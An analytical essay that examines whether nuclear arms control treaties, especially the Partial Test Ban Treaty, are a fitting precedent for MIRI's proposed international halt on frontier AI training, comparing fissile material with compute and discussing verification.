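# Nuclear arms control as a precedent for an international halt on frontier AI

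## The nuclear treaties and the proposed halt on frontier AI

Nuclear arms control is the body of treaties, inspections and informal understandings through which states have limited the testing, spread and number of nuclear weapons since the Second World War. Some researchers and campaigners now cite it as a precedent because they want governments to agree on an international halt to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which developers train on very large numbers of specialised chips. Their main fear is superintelligence, or AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, which people might be unable to control. They argue that if Washington and Moscow could restrain their most powerful weapons, Washington and Beijing can restrain frontier AI. Critics answer that AI makes money, that developers in many places can build it, and that there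 is no visible weapon to count.

One of the most detailed proposals for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation in California. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Most of the precedents listed in MIRI's *Summary* of the draft are nuclear. Whether they fit depends on physics, computing and what the nuclear agreements restrained.

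### Why a bomb depends on scarce material

When a neutron strikes the nucleus of certain heavy atoms, the nucleus splits, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split further nuclei. Fissile material is material that can sustain this chain reaction, and the two kinds that matter in practice are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, recounts in the magazine Asterisk how quickly the knowledge of how to build a bomb stopped being secret. Fissile material is harder to get, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) calls the lack of it the main constraint on building a weapon.

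Mined uranium is only about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, a slightly heavier form, or isotope, of the element. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, describes the usual method in *What is Uranium?* (2023). Operators turn the uranium into a gas and pump it into fast-spinning cylinders called centrifuges. The heavier atoms drift towards the wall, and operators draw off the slightly richer gas near the centre and repeat the process. Most power reactors need fuel enriched to 3 to 5 percent. Uranium above 20 percent counts as highly enriched, and bomb-makers generally want 90 percent or more.

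Reactor fuel is closer to bomb material than those percentages suggest. If a plant started with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven of them uranium-235, and removed only uranium-238, 175 atoms would remain at 4 percent enrichment, 35 at 20 percent, and about eight at 90 percent. The plant would discard 825 atoms to reach reactor fuel and fewer than 170 more to reach weapon grade. Real plants lose some uranium-235 along the way, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Uranium Enrichment* (2021) still puts the work of reaching 20 percent at about 90 percent of the work of reaching weapon grade.

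Once a country has mastered centrifuges, it can arrange the same machines to produce either reactor fuel or the 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium that are enough for a bomb. AP cites an IAEA figure of 441 kilograms for Iran's stock of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, which is only a short step from 90 percent. Breakout time is how long a state that abandons its commitments needs to reach the forbidden capability.

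Plutonium is the other route to a bomb, and it also involves reactors. Some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Engineers can then separate the plutonium chemically from the spent fuel, which is called reprocessing. The IAEA assumes that eight kilograms are enough for a first bomb.

Analysts disagree about how much ordinary power stations matter here. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation considers them a minor risk, because only about 1 percent of their spent fuel is fissile plutonium and a bomb's worth would take very long to accumulate. The claim about accumulation is hard to accept, because a large power reactor discharges something like 20 tonnes of spent fuel a year, and 1 percent of that is 200 kilograms, far more than one bomb needs. The better reason to consider the risk minor is that a bomb-maker can't use the plutonium without a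 reprocessing plant, which needs heavy shielding and remote handling. The plutonium's isotopic mix is less of an obstacle than people often suppose, because even a weapon that fizzled could yield about a kiloton, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

Civilian and military nuclear programmes share mines, enrichment plants and reactors. Because the technology is dual use, the IAEA keeps accounts of nuclear material, under a system called safeguards, to check that none of it is diverted from peaceful use.

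### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, which developers set by training rather than by hand. In training, the model is given an example, such as a passage of text with the next word hidden, and its prediction is compared with the real word. An algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Developers repeat this process across billions or trillions of examples.

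Training a frontier AI model requires chips, data and algorithms. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, the first and most computationally intensive stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers then refine the model in a shorter stage by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model, for example to plan a trip, is called inference.

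The usual measure of a training run is its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. An Nvidia H100, the chip analysts use as a unit for counting AI hardware, performs on the order of 10^15 operations a second. A run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore take one H100 about 3,000 years, or 100,000 of them 12 days, at a perfect efficiency that no real run achieves. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report, as cited in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

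Training a frontier model produces a file of weights. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a wallet-sized drive. Anyone who has the file can run the model without repeating the training, though the largest models still need a lot of chips to run. Some developers publish their weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall published weights and that users can more easily remove the model's safeguards. Even if a developer keeps its weights secret, others can reproduce some of the model's capabilities through distillation, which means training a smaller "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs a stronger model to start from, so it cannot advance the frontier, but it does spread existing capabilities.

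Robichaud considers computing power the likely AI counterpart to enriched uranium and plutonium, a scarce input that regulators could focus on. The comparison seems right for training, but once a model is trained, copying it takes only storage, whereas every additional bomb needs more fissile material. Controls on chips can prevent a model from being trained and limit how widely people run it, but they can do little about a copy that is already outside its developer's control.

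### What the nuclear agreements restrained

Much of the argument about precedent goes wrong because people on each side have different nuclear treaties in mind. Under test bans, the parties stop exploding nuclear devices, but those that have weapons keep them. Non-proliferation agreements restrict who may have weapons. Arms limitation agreements restrict how many weapons the parties have, but leave them armed. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is an arms limitation agreement that set the limit at zero for one class of missile.

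The list below gives years of signature. The dates and terms of the treaties between Washington and Moscow largely follow Ivanova (2026), the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) and Global Zero's *From SALT to START*.

- **1946, Baruch Plan.** American proposal for international control of atomic energy; the Soviet Union opposed it and no agreement followed.
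- **1956, IAEA Statute.** Founding document of the agency that inspects civilian nuclear material.
- **1963, Partial Test Ban Treaty.** No nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space or under water.
- **1967, Treaty of Tlatelolco.** No nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean.
- **1968, Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).** Five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament; all other parties forgo the bomb.
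- **1972, SALT I Interim Agreement.** Temporary freeze on American and Soviet long-range missile launchers.
- **1972, Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty.** Tight limits on defences against long-range missiles, until the United States withdrew in 2002.
- **1974, Threshold Test Ban Treaty.** No American or Soviet underground tests above 150 kilotons.
- **1974, export "trigger list".** Nuclear exporters agree which goods require IAEA safeguards.
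- **1979, SALT II.** Broader limits on long-range weapons; never in force.
- **1987, INF Treaty.** No American or Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range; ended in 2019.
- **1991, START I.** Deep cuts in long-range weapons, in force from December 1994 to December 2009.
- **1996, Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.** No nuclear test explosions anywhere; still not in force.
- **2002, Moscow Treaty.** Between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each.
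- **2010, New START.** At most 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each; expired in February 2026.
- **2017, Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons.** A complete ban, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

Efforts to prevent proliferation and efforts to limit existing arsenals had quite different results. Only nine countries have the bomb today, and Robichaud credits non-proliferation with much of that. He is less impressed by the efforts to limit arsenals. By his count, the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 nuclear weapons when the Cold War ended. Someone who cites "the nuclear precedent" for AI could mean either result.

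### What a halt would stop

A halt is an agreed stop to building more capable AI, with existing models still in use. It resembles a test ban in that both stop an activity. Scher and colleagues would keep their proposed halt in place until developers can build superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades.

If developers agreed to a slowdown in which they trained each new generation of models after two years instead of one, they would reach the same capabilities later, with more time to prepare. Under a halt, they would stop developing more capable models, and the parties would need a further decision to resume.

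Proposals for a halt usually include a cap on training size, but whether a cap amounts to a halt depends largely on its level. A cap far above the largest run so far would not stop any training on the day it took effect. *Taking control* (2023) recommended an initial ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues chose the same figure two years later. That is about a hundredth of the size of the largest runs of 2025.

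Even a low cap leaves gaps. Better algorithms and data let developers get more capability out of the same number of operations, which is why the MIRI draft also restricts some AI research. Recent gains have also come increasingly from refining models after the main training run and from giving them more computing power while they work on a problem, neither of which is covered by a cap on the main run. The draft sets a separate, lower limit for refinement.

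Rules on the military use of AI are separate from a halt on its development. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible but that states might agree to prohibit particular applications. A promise never to let an algorithm launch a nuclear weapon would be one such rule. Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found that scenario fairly easy to disavow, though they have made no formal commitments. A state could make such a promise and still start a record training run without breaking it. A halt on its own would not prevent any army from using the models it already has.

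### Where nuclear arms control stands in 2026

The nuclear precedent is in poor shape. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Russia had already suspended its participation in February 2023, as the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia (2026) acknowledged. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the numerical limits for one more year, but without verification (checks that each side is complying). According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea but apparently gave no formal reply before the treaty expired.

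The UN Secretary-General, Guterres (2026), said in *Statement by the Secretary-General* that the US and Russian arsenals were without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century. This slightly overstates how continuous the binding limits had been, because SALT II never entered into force, and in the years before START I, restraint on long-range missiles depended largely on nonbinding promises from each side. Still, for most of the time since the early 1970s, the two governments had some kind of agreed ceiling or were at least negotiating one.

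A replacement for New START would have to be broader, because American officials want it to cover all Russian nuclear weapons and address China's growing arsenal, according to Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* cites reports that Washington and Moscow have agreed to keep discussing a successor. Perry World House doubts that the Cold War's two-power model can be adapted for three nuclear peers. That doubt is directly relevant to AI proposals that begin with a deal between two leading powers.

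The NPT is still in force, with 191 parties, but its last three review conferences have ended without agreement on a joint assessment of the treaty. The most recent closed on 22 May 2026 after four weeks. Disagreement over Iran blocked the final attempts at a consensus document, and the UN's *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records the American delegate suggesting that the review process may have lost its relevance. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out that the legal obligations remain whether or not a conference produces a text. The next review conference is in 2031.

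## The argument from nuclear precedent, premise by premise

The expiry of New START weakens the case for a halt less than it might seem to, because advocates cite the nuclear treaties mainly for what they achieved while in force. Two governments that each expected the other to cheat still agreed to stop some activities and limit others. Advocates think governments could do the same with frontier AI.

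### Who makes the argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction. They published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the book's website. They say they are not well versed in international law and offer the text as an illustration. The treaty itself appeals to nuclear history, since in its preamble the parties recall "the precedent of prior arms control and nonproliferation agreements".

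MIRI's Technical Governance Team reworked that text into the agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. Many of the articles are nearly identical, but the two versions divide power differently. Under the website draft, a new International Superintelligence Agency answers to a council of 15 states, which decides most things by majority. In the later version, the council starts with only the United States and China, each with a veto, which is closer to the Cold War treaties between two superpowers. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking smaller steps first, while Scher and colleagues describe a gradual route.

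A much larger group asks for far less than a halt. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they want Washington to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They want to be able to slow down later, and do not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they don't want a pause.

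### The steps of the argument

The advocates don't set their case out as a numbered argument, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Rival states have restrained a strategic technology.
2. They did so without trusting each other.
3. The conditions that let them do it exist for AI, or governments can create them.
4. So an international halt on frontier AI is feasible.

That rivals have restrained a strategic technology is true, though the restraint was partial, since both sides stayed heavily armed.

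The lack of trust is also well documented. Under SALT I and the ABM Treaty, each government checked on the other through national technical means, which are its own satellites, sensors and other remote intelligence. But *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) quotes the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who point out that the transparency needed to prove compliance can also reveal weaknesses that the other side could exploit. The same problem would arise in a data centre that handles military work. Scher and colleagues would allow fewer foreign inspectors and more automated monitoring at sensitive sites, though they concede that other parties might think this unfair.

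Most of the disagreement is about whether the right conditions exist for AI, or could exist. Some conditions are technical. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" state that the world currently lacks the tools to pace development, so advocates of a halt have to argue that people can build them in time. Other conditions are political. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that, as of mid-2025, neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to stop.

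Advocates of a halt expect governments to become more willing to accept one if leaders come to understand the danger. The shared interest in restraint could then be stronger than it was with nuclear weapons. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) argues that a bomb gives its owner an advantage over opponents, whereas a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill its makers too. This strengthens the case for restraint only if governments believe it, because a government that expects to control its own superintelligence has a strong reason to build it first.

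The critics' three main objections are that AI has no visible weapon, is too widely developed and is worth too much money. All three are about whether conditions for AI are similar enough to those for nuclear arms control.

### What "feasible" could mean

The argument's conclusion can vary widely in strength. The weakest version is that restraint between rivals is possible, and one real case, such as START I, is enough to establish that.

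A stronger conclusion is that governments can copy the nuclear mechanisms, such as declarations, inspections and numerical caps. Supporting it requires comparing missiles and uranium with chips and software for each mechanism, and the answer may differ between them. The strongest conclusion is that a halt is likely. Supporting that requires some idea of how often such attempts succeed and whether the governments concerned want this one to succeed.

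A lot of the debate misses the point because people mix up these claims. The difference between chips and uranium is a real problem for copying inspections, but it doesn't show that rivals can never restrain themselves. Similarly, a list of treaties doesn't show that a halt is likely.

Aaron Scher, the lead author of the MIRI agreement, presented the work in August 2025 at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. He said that the things he was proposing "have been done before to some extent". He did not claim that a treaty would be easy, and said he cited history to answer people who think regulating AI development is crazy. He then listed ways in which AI differs from earlier cases. Governments own nuclear weapons, but private companies build AI. The features that make an AI system more useful also make it more dangerous. There is no general agreement that AI is dangerous, and the market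 is far larger than any that earlier agreements restricted.

Later in the same talk Scher claimed that the treaty "works", meaning that it would prevent superintelligence if governments implemented it. For the limits on computing he relied on facts about the hardware, such as how few factories make AI chips. For the research ban and enforcement he went back to precedent, including the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions and the Iran nuclear deal, to show that governments have taken similar steps before. In the published agreement, Scher and colleagues say precedent shows that governments can carry out such a plan, but not that the plan will be effective. They also make the slightly stronger claim that earlier agreements show similar mechanisms to be politically feasible. Such mechanisms were feasible for missiles in 1987, but whether they are feasible for AI now depends on the political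 will that Scher and colleagues say is missing.

### The agreement MIRI proposes

The MIRI agreement caps new training runs at 10^24 FLOP and the refining of existing models at 10^23. Scher and colleagues chose the lower figure because between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025. They think it is too late to stop people from running the published ones, but still possible to stop large modifications to them.

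For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must submit its training code and data in advance. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP have no oversight. The agreement's technical body can allow exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

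The parties must also declare every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. On fairly optimistic assumptions about efficiency, they would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. An undeclared cluster just under the limit could therefore carry out small training runs but would struggle to break the ban. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach 10^24 in under three hours, so inspectors would need to know what the large sites are doing as well as where they are. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all the clusters. That looks ambitious, since Scher and colleagues themselves expect finding the smallest ones to take about two years.

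Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and its developer would not have to tell anyone. The agreement therefore restricts research into more efficient general-purpose training, better AI chips, and methods of training outside monitored facilities. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis stays legal. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research.

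Enforcement begins with diplomacy and sanctions and can escalate, as a last resort, to military strikes on AI hardware. A country that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters before it leaves.

The rules for challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected secret sites, have a weakness. The host country must admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the council approves the visit by consensus. Since the United States and China are the council's first members, either could block an inspection on its own territory, and the other would then have to rely on its own intelligence. In the website draft, a majority of the 15-member council can approve an inspection.

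Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt all this at once. They sketch six stages, as a hypothetical path rather than a recommendation:

- **Declarations.** The United States and China rule out certain uses of AI, including being first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips.
- **Disclosure.** They set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential information about their most consequential systems each year, and give notice of large training runs.
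- **Negotiation.** They negotiate the limits and test ways of checking how chips are used.
- **Adoption.** The full agreement takes effect.
- **Preparation.** Countries use the time to work on safety and on the social effects of superintelligence.
- **Safe development.** They build superintelligence once they have solved those problems.

### Which nuclear agreements the draft cites

Scher and colleagues attach a note on precedent to almost every article. The notes draw on nuclear agreements as well as the Chemical Weapons Convention, a 1922 naval treaty and others, but the table lists only the nuclear agreements. Article II contains definitions.

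| Part of the draft | Nuclear agreements cited | What they are cited for |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | NPT | Wording about shared danger and shared benefits |
| I. Purpose | NPT | A central promise in the opening article |
| III. Governing bodies | INF, START I, START II, New START; NPT | Each party checks the other; Taiwan follows the NPT without being a party |
| IV. Training caps | Threshold Test Ban Treaty; START I | A numerical cap; limits set below existing levels |
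| V. Declaring chips | START I; SALT I, ABM, INF; NPT; Partial Test Ban Treaty | Site data and inspections; no interference with the other side's intelligence gathering; starting with what is easy to detect |
| VI. Chip production | INF; NPT | Monitoring of former missile factories; export limits |
| VII. Chip use | INF; START I; IAEA safeguards | Monitoring around sites; shared data from missile tests; cameras and seals |
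| VIII. Restricted research | None | |
| IX. Checks on research | IAEA Additional Protocol | Inspectors may interview staff |
| X. Intelligence and inspections | ABM, INF, Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, New START; START I | Use of national technical means; on-site checks |
| XI. Disputes | None | |
| XII. Use of force | 2015 Iran nuclear deal | Lifting of sanctions in return for limits |
| XIII. Testing models | START I | Shared data from missile tests |
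| XIV. Revision | NPT | Regular review conferences |
| XV. Withdrawal | NPT | Sanctions on North Korea after it had left |

Most of what the draft borrows concerns physical things that inspectors can locate and watch. Its restrictions on research have no precedent in a nuclear treaty. The closest model is an American law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists. Even that precedent is uncertain, because American courts have never settled whether the rule is constitutional. In his talk, Scher called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

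The rules on withdrawal also go beyond anything Scher and colleagues readily find in the historical record. Most of the mechanisms have some precedent, but governments used them in separate agreements with different members. MIRI's proposal combines the NPT's near-universal membership with stricter limits on the leading powers than the NPT placed on countries that already had the bomb.

### When arms control succeeds

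Lamberth and Scharre, two defence analysts, looked at historical cases to work out why some attempts at arms control succeed. They studied military uses of AI rather than a halt on development, but their test is general enough to apply to both. It has two parts, desirability and feasibility, and they define feasibility more specifically than the advocates do.

Desirability depends on how a government weighs a weapon's military value against its horribleness, which includes cruelty to soldiers, harm to civilians and the risk of destabilising international relations. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical weapons, yet states have banned chemical weapons and not nuclear ones. Lamberth and Scharre attribute this to the bomb's unique political value, and conclude that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that aren't especially valuable.

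This makes a halt less likely, since frontier AI looks very valuable. But they also find that governments may want to control a weapon that could set off a costly arms race or tempt someone to strike first, as with missile defences. Developing superintelligence could do both.

Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can comply and verify that others do, and how many countries have to take part. A cap of 10^24 FLOP is clear, but a ban on research that would "materially advance toward" superintelligence is much less clear, and officials would have to keep deciding what it covers.

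Compliance can fail by accident. Germany and Britain avoided bombing each other's cities early in the Second World War, until German bombers flew off course in August 1940 and hit central London. Britain retaliated against Berlin, and the restraint ended. Under an AI halt, governments would have to answer for private companies and individual researchers, over whom they have less control than over their own air forces.

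The small number of parties made Cold War arms control easier, because two superpowers could settle most issues between them. A halt on frontier AI could also begin with two countries, but others would soon have to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

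Lamberth and Scharre treat success as a matter of degree, so for them an agreement can be worth having even if some parties violate it or it lasts only a few decades. MIRI's standard is much stricter. In a separate post on countries that refuse to join, MIRI aims for membership at least as wide as the NPT's. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the NPT, and North Korea did so after leaving it, but most people still count the treaty as a success. Scher and colleagues regard a single superintelligence built by a non-member as comparable in danger to a mass nuclear exchange, so they would consider a halt with the same record a failure.

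### What a list of successes leaves out

The table lists only agreements that governments signed, and the record would look worse with the failures included. It omits the Baruch Plan because nobody signed it, but includes START II and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, neither of which ever entered into force. The draft's other precedents include the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union joined and then secretly violated on a large scale. Lamberth and Scharre describe arms control as "the exception, rather than the rule" when countries compete to develop weapons.

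How much the failures of arms control matter depends on what the precedent is meant to show. If it is meant to show only that restraint is possible, the failures are irrelevant. If it is meant to show that governments can copy the nuclear mechanisms, the failures that matter are those in which inspectors were in place and missed something. To show that a halt is likely, an advocate would need a full count of attempts, and it isn't obvious what to count, because many ideas for restraint were never negotiated. The count would also have to include successes that never became treaties, since Lamberth and Scharre find that informal agreements and even tacit cooperation have sometimes worked, and that legal status makes little difference.

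Advocates can reasonably reply that they are describing what governments could do if leaders became convinced that superintelligence might kill everyone, not predicting from an average. In that case the average attempt at arms control is a poor guide, and the useful comparison is with the few occasions when rival governments had recently frightened each other badly. The clearest example is the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis.

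## What the Partial Test Ban Treaty stopped and what it left alone

The Cuban missile crisis helped bring about the Partial Test Ban Treaty, but the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had already been arguing about a test ban for years. The argument began because of fallout, the radioactive debris that a nuclear explosion in the open air scatters over a wide area.

### Fallout and the first moratorium

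Public alarm grew after Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific in early 1954. The testers expected a yield of about 8 megatons and got 15, roughly a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. A declassified American military analysis, reproduced in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), found that the fallout made around 5,000 square miles hazardous to human life. The fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and one of the crew died. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which favoured testing, denied that the tests harmed anyone's health. An American government study in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths.

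President Eisenhower complained in 1954 that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would unilaterally stop testing, and that summer scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether secret tests could be detected. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts would detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries hurried through more tests in September and October, the Soviet Union despite its March announcement, and then stopped without a treaty or inspectors.

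This moratorium lasted almost three years and is probably the closest thing in nuclear history to an informal halt. It did little to reduce testing overall. The Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* (1997), which reproduces figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, counts 116 tests in 1958, more than twice as many as in any earlier year. The three governments then conducted none in 1959 or 1960. On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed testing, and it carried out 59 tests by the end of December. Testing on that scale requires preparation, so the Soviet Union must have been preparing while the moratorium held. In 1962 the world total reached 178, still the record. From 1958 to 1962 the average was 74 tests a year, compared with 55 in 1957.

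A halt on AI could go the same way if companies kept buying chips and planning large training runs for when it lapsed. The MIRI draft tries to prevent this by requiring a country to give up its large clusters before it withdraws. Countries that tested nuclear weapons faced no similar requirement.

### The quarrel over inspections

Negotiators wanted to turn the moratorium into a permanent ban on all tests, but they failed because underground tests were hard to identify. An explosion in the atmosphere leaves debris that aircraft can sample far away. An underground explosion sends out seismic waves, but in 1960 scientists using distant instruments often couldn't distinguish them from the waves of a small earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious events.

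American underground tests in late 1958 seemed to show that the problem was worse than the Geneva scientists had thought, but Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Their work was so secret that the error took years to find. Meanwhile Edward Teller, director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued that a tester could muffle an underground explosion so that only a third or even a tenth of the energy passed into the rock.

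The two sides nearly agreed anyway. By the spring of 1960 they had settled on a ban on all tests except small underground ones, which a moratorium would cover. Before their leaders could work out the remaining details, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and the planned summit collapsed.

Under Kennedy the dispute narrowed to the number of inspections a year. The Americans usually asked for 20, enough to check 20 percent of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory. They later came down to between eight and ten, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. The Soviets usually offered three. They withdrew that offer in late 1961 and offered two or three again at the end of 1962.

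The final offers of three and five inspections seem too close to have prevented a treaty. Suppose a government hid five illegal tests among 100 unidentified events, and inspectors chose which events to visit at random. The chance that they would visit at least one of the five tests is roughly 67 percent with 20 inspections, 41 percent with ten, 23 percent with five and 14 percent with three. Either offer would have been a weak check in that case. But intelligence could have pointed inspectors to the likelier sites, and because the Americans were overcounting earthquakes, each visit would have been more useful than officials in Washington believed. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought the United States would be in more danger without a treaty than with an imperfect one.

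Each side also had reasons for its position on inspections that had little to do with seismology. Eisenhower liked the idea of putting "qualified observers" inside the Soviet Union. Khrushchev regarded the proposed inspectors as spies and wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made Kennedy and Khrushchev more eager for a treaty, but underground tests were still just as hard to identify from a distance. When talks resumed in January 1963, they immediately stalled over inspections, according to a history published by the IAEA. An American proposal from 1959 avoided the problem by banning all tests except underground ones, without inspections. Khrushchev had always refused it, but he accepted it in the late spring of 1963, and he warmly praised a conciliatory speech that Kennedy gave that June. The three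 governments signed the treaty in Moscow on 5 August, less than a month after negotiations began there.

The treaty required no inspections because each government could detect the forbidden tests with its own instruments. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The American military chiefs, whose opposition could have defeated it, had agreed to support it once the White House accepted their conditions on continued testing and better monitoring.

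### Where the tests went

The parties gave up nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They also gave up any other nuclear explosion that sends radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders (official British text, FCDO 1964). The test counts in the table below are based on the Acronym Institute's figures, and the atmospheric columns include a few underwater tests.

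| Country | Atmospheric, to end of 1963 | Atmospheric, 1964–1996 | Underground, to end of 1963 | Underground, 1964–1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 217 | 0 | 132 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 0 | 2 | 494 |
| Britain | 21 | 0 | 2 | 22 |
| France | 4 | 46 | 5 | 155 |
| China | 0 | 23 | 0 | 22 |

The three original parties never again tested above ground. They carried out 1,199 underground tests after 1963, about twice as many as all their earlier tests combined. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, the overwhelming majority of all nuclear tests were for developing weapons and studying their effects. Underground testing let weapons laboratories prove new warhead designs, including those for the multiple-warhead missiles that both superpowers deployed in the 1970s. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped the superpowers develop weapons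 by making underground testing routine.

The move underground still hampered testing, more so for the Soviet Union than for the United States. Before the treaty, the Soviet Union had carried out only two underground tests, compared with 132 by the United States. It conducted 79 tests of all kinds in 1962 but only nine in 1964, and it didn't exceed 20 in a year until 1971. Underground tests are also more expensive. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the extra expense helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons, though he agrees that the treaty did little to limit the superpower arms race.

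Kennedy had hoped the treaty would also limit the spread of nuclear weapons. He feared a world in the 1970s with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers, and he and his advisers thought a treaty would put pressure on China in particular. They even considered joint military action with the Soviet Union against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev didn't respond to American hints. China refused to sign and tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, 14 months after the signing in Moscow. France also refused. Both considered the treaty hypocritical because the countries behind it had already finished the atmospheric tests they needed. France continued atmospheric testing until 1974 and China until 1980.

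The harm from fallout accumulates with each test, so stopping the largest testers was worth a great deal even though France and China carried on with those 69 tests. If advocates of a halt are right about superintelligence, its danger doesn't build up gradually in this way, and a single project outside the agreement could be enough to cause the disaster they fear.

The two cases also differ in what people feared. Fallout was a by-product of testing, so Washington and Moscow could get rid of it while keeping their weapons and even designing better ones, without giving up much that they valued. With superintelligence, people fear the capability itself. An AI treaty modeled on the 1963 one would address some harmful side effect of AI development but let the development continue, which is what a halt is meant to prevent.

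Advocates can reply that the treaty was a first step. The US State Department, also quoted by the Nuclear Museum, concedes that it had little practical effect on weapons development but considers it an important precedent for later arms control. Baker (2023) gives this view some support in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finding that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one. But another 33 years passed before governments had a treaty against all nuclear tests, and that treaty has never entered into force.

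### The bans on underground tests

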